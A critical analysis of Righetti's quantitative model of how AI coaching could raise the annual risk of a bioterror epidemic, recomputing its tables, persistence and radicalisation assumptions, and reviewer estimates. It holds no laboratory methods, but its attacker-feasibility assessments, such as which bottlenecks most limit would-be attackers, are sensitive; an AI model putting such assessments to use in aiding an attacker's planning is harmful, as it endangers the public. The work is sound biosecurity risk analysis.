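Righetti compares the present risk with the risk after AI has become a good coach, assuming that nobody adds safeguards. In this scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises graduates' rate of laboratory success over three months from 1% to 11%. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts considers satisfactory. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such gain in laboratory success, but the AI models it used are now old.

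The second kind of help, with planning, does not change the model's figure for operational success. Graduates who needed AI to succeed in the laboratory would probably be less able than those who managed without it, and Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly make up for this.

### What the operational figure means

The summary table lists the operational figure as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", at 67% for specialists and 33% for each of the other two groups. But in the section that derives it, the figure is a success rate, at 65% for specialists and 26% for each of the other two groups.

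The figure for the operational stage is a success rate, since about two-thirds of the specialists who could make a virus in the laboratory (22,000 of 33,000) remain after that stage. Righetti also says that specialists have the higher figure because they seem better able to overcome the practical obstacles.

If the table's figures meant that 67% of specialists and 26% of everyone else were stopped, graduates would already account for half the risk without AI, and specialists for only a third. Even when read correctly, the graduates' figure is uncertain, because the text accompanying the table gives 50% instead of 26%, which would nearly double their risk.

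### From specialists to graduates

The table uses the success rates of 65%, 26% and 26%. Where a cell has two figures, the second applies after AI coaching. The last three rows are calculated from the rows above.

| | Specialists | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
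| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| People able to do it | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Releases per 1,000 years | 5.9 → 11.7 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |
| Share of the risk | 74% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 7% → 18% |

Without AI, 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 = 52,000 graduates are able to carry out an attack. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, they cause about 1.6 releases in 1,000 years.

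All three groups together cause about eight releases per 1,000 years without AI and 56 with it. One in five releases becomes an epidemic, so AI raises the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because they come from simulations that draw each factor from a range. The rounded inputs are also inconsistent in places. For example, the derivation gives the others' laboratory success as 0.05% rather than 0.1%, but using 0.05% would raise the specialists' initial share only from 74% to 76%.

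In this model, the specialists' risk doubles, but their share of the total risk falls because the graduates' risk grows more than twentyfold. Graduates account for about 68% of the added risk, the others for 20% and specialists for 12%.

Laboratory skill is the biggest practical limit for every group, and it limits people with less training much more. Perfect laboratory success would multiply releases by five for the specialists and by 100 for the graduates, while perfect operational success would multiply them by only about 1.5 for the specialists and four for the graduates.

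### The overall estimate and its reviewers

Righetti estimates that AI coaching would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%, or from roughly one every 670 years to one every 100. His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Much of the uncertainty affects both estimates equally. If radicalisation is rarer than he thinks, for example, both are too high. The overlap between the ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

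He also estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750, not 2,000. The published figure is the median of the simulations, and a small chance of an enormous epidemic pulls the average above the median. "Expected deaths" usually means the average, so the headline figures are probably too low under the model's assumptions.

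Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). They had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which makes their agreement with him weaker evidence. The medians also don't show how sharply the reviewers disagreed. Some of their 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The subject specialists expected the number of people able to carry out an attack to grow about fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas Righetti estimated elevenfold growth. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor".

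*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) offers a more independent comparison, because it surveyed 46 subject specialists and 22 forecasters who had not seen the model's estimates. On the question most similar to the model's, the median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to about 2%. These figures are higher than the model's, perhaps because the question also covered epidemics caused by laboratory accidents. The proportional increase, about sevenfold, was similar to the model's.

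### Why modest help adds little

Most people who start a difficult project give up, and Righetti estimates how quickly would-be attackers would do so. Of those who spend at least one month, he expects about 32% to spend three months, 16% to spend six and 8% to spend twelve. The share halves each time the number of months doubles, so it is roughly 1/*t* after *t* months.

He based this on records of past plots and the survey by Williams and colleagues, then checked it against dieting trials, New Year's resolutions and online courses. The evidence is thin. At least 3 of 13 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots (23%) lasted a year, and some of the shorter ones ended in arrest, so attackers may be more persistent than he assumes. But people who gave up early tend to be missing from the records, which would make attackers look more persistent than they are. His range for the share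 lasting a year is 2% to 30%.

The next table applies these rates to 1,000 graduates who each spend at least one month trying. The chances of success are the survey's median answers for three, six and twelve months, and people who stop before three months are assumed to fail.

| Time given | People | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 680 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 160 | 0.8% | 1.3 |
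| 6 to 12 months | 80 | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 12 months or more | 80 | 7% | 5.6 |

The total is 9.7 successes, close to the 1% that Righetti assumes for graduates. More than half come from the 80 people who last a year.

If AI halved the time needed to reach any given chance of success, the total would double to about 2%, because twice as many people last half as long. That is still far below 11%. Even if the 80 most persistent people all succeeded because of AI, the total would be only 8.4%. To reach 11%, AI would have to make success much more likely for people who now give up within a year, including many who last only a few months.

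Using a trial result in the model is also a problem because volunteers in a three-month trial are paid to stay until the end, whereas on these estimates only 32% of attackers who give one month would last three. If 11% of those who lasted three months succeeded, that would be 3.5% of those who gave one month. People who continued for longer would raise this figure, but it would reach 11% only if about a third of all those who lasted at least three months succeeded.

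Righetti nevertheless applies 11% to the whole group. Using 3.5% for graduates would lower the total risk after coaching from 1.1% to about 0.7% a year. Specialists and graduates would each contribute about a third of that. The full shift towards graduates therefore requires AI to help impatient people succeed quickly or persuade them to keep going.

### How much depends on guesses about intent

Radicalisation is the hardest factor to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* presents a similar model but gives no values for how often people would attempt a biological attack. Righetti does give values, but his 90% range for graduates spans a factor of 100, from 0.003 to 0.3 per million a year.

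He assumes that specialists are ten times as likely to try as graduates, partly because they know more about the option and have a better chance of success. The anthrax case suggests that such intent is very rare even among specialists, but it cannot show how much rarer it is among everyone else. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, and two argued the opposite. If all three groups were equally likely to try, specialists would account for only 16% of the risk without AI. Specialists therefore dominate the model because of his assumption about their intent as well as their skill.

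One of the comparisons behind the graduates' rate also seems to be wrong. The main text gives the rate of plots against US presidents as about 0.1 per million people a year. In the appendix, the same 32 plots give a rate of 0.0025 per million, which is about right for 175 million adults over nearly 80 years. The graduates' rate of 0.03 lies between the 0.1 and a figure of 0.01 drawn from past biological cases, so it may be too high. But Righetti reasonably expects official records to miss many attempts.

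Who gains most could change if the true rate is low. If graduates and others both started at 0.003 per million, the bottom of his ranges, and AI still doubled those rates, the annual risk would rise from 0.12% to 0.37%. Specialists would account for 64% of that risk even after coaching.

The model also gives every group the same chance of causing an epidemic and the same number of deaths per epidemic. One reviewer expected specialists to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as graduates. If specialists' epidemics killed only ten times as many people as anyone else's, specialists would account for about 72% of expected deaths after coaching. Graduates can therefore make up most of the added attackers without causing most of the deaths.

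### When success looks feasible

Righetti doubles the radicalisation rates of graduates and others because he assumes more of them would try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. Kempkey and colleagues also expect more attempts. History gives this idea some support, since al-Zawahiri became interested in biological weapons after reading how easy they supposedly were to make. But three reviewers thought raising these rates was too speculative or chose not to do it.

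The doubling accounts for nearly half the increase in risk. These totals use the same rounded inputs as the first table.

| What changes | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No AI coaching | 0.16% |
| Attempts double, but skill does not improve | 0.20% |
| Skill improves, but attempts do not rise | 0.68% |
| Skill improves and attempts double | 1.13% |

Doubling attempts does little by itself because most of the additional people would fail, but it matters much more once AI has made them competent. Righetti's simulations show the same interaction on a larger scale. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their radicalisation rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

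Doubling is a cautious assumption if people respond strongly to their chances of success. If attempts in each group rose in proportion to laboratory success, the annual risk would reach about 5%. That much growth seems unlikely, because many people who want to kill have no interest in starting an epidemic, which could also kill their own families and supporters. Righetti cites research suggesting that COVID-19 did not lead al-Qaeda or the Islamic State to think noticeably more about biological weapons, though lone actors may respond differently.

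He leaves specialists' radicalisation rate unchanged even though AI doubles their laboratory success. If their attempts doubled too, the total would rise from 1.1% to 1.4%, and specialists' share of it from 21% to 34%.

### Organised groups

Righetti leaves organised groups out of the model because he wanted to study people who almost certainly cannot carry out such an attack today. One assessment he cites puts the chance of success at 40% to 50% for somewhat capable groups and 0% to 5% for novices. If that is right, AI could multiply a group's chance of success by at most 2.5, while a novice's could rise many times over.

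The failed biological programmes of Aum and al-Qaeda make 40% to 50% look high. The comparison is loose because neither group was trying to engineer a virus, but groups may have more room to improve than the assessment suggests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that groups can also make better use of AI help than lone actors, because they can pool skills.

Adding groups could therefore change both the total and the shares. There are far fewer capable groups than graduates, but a group that wants to attack can recruit a specialist and replace members who give up. The 61% share for graduates applies only among people acting alone or in very small cells, so it does not show whether AI would add more danger through them than through organised groups.
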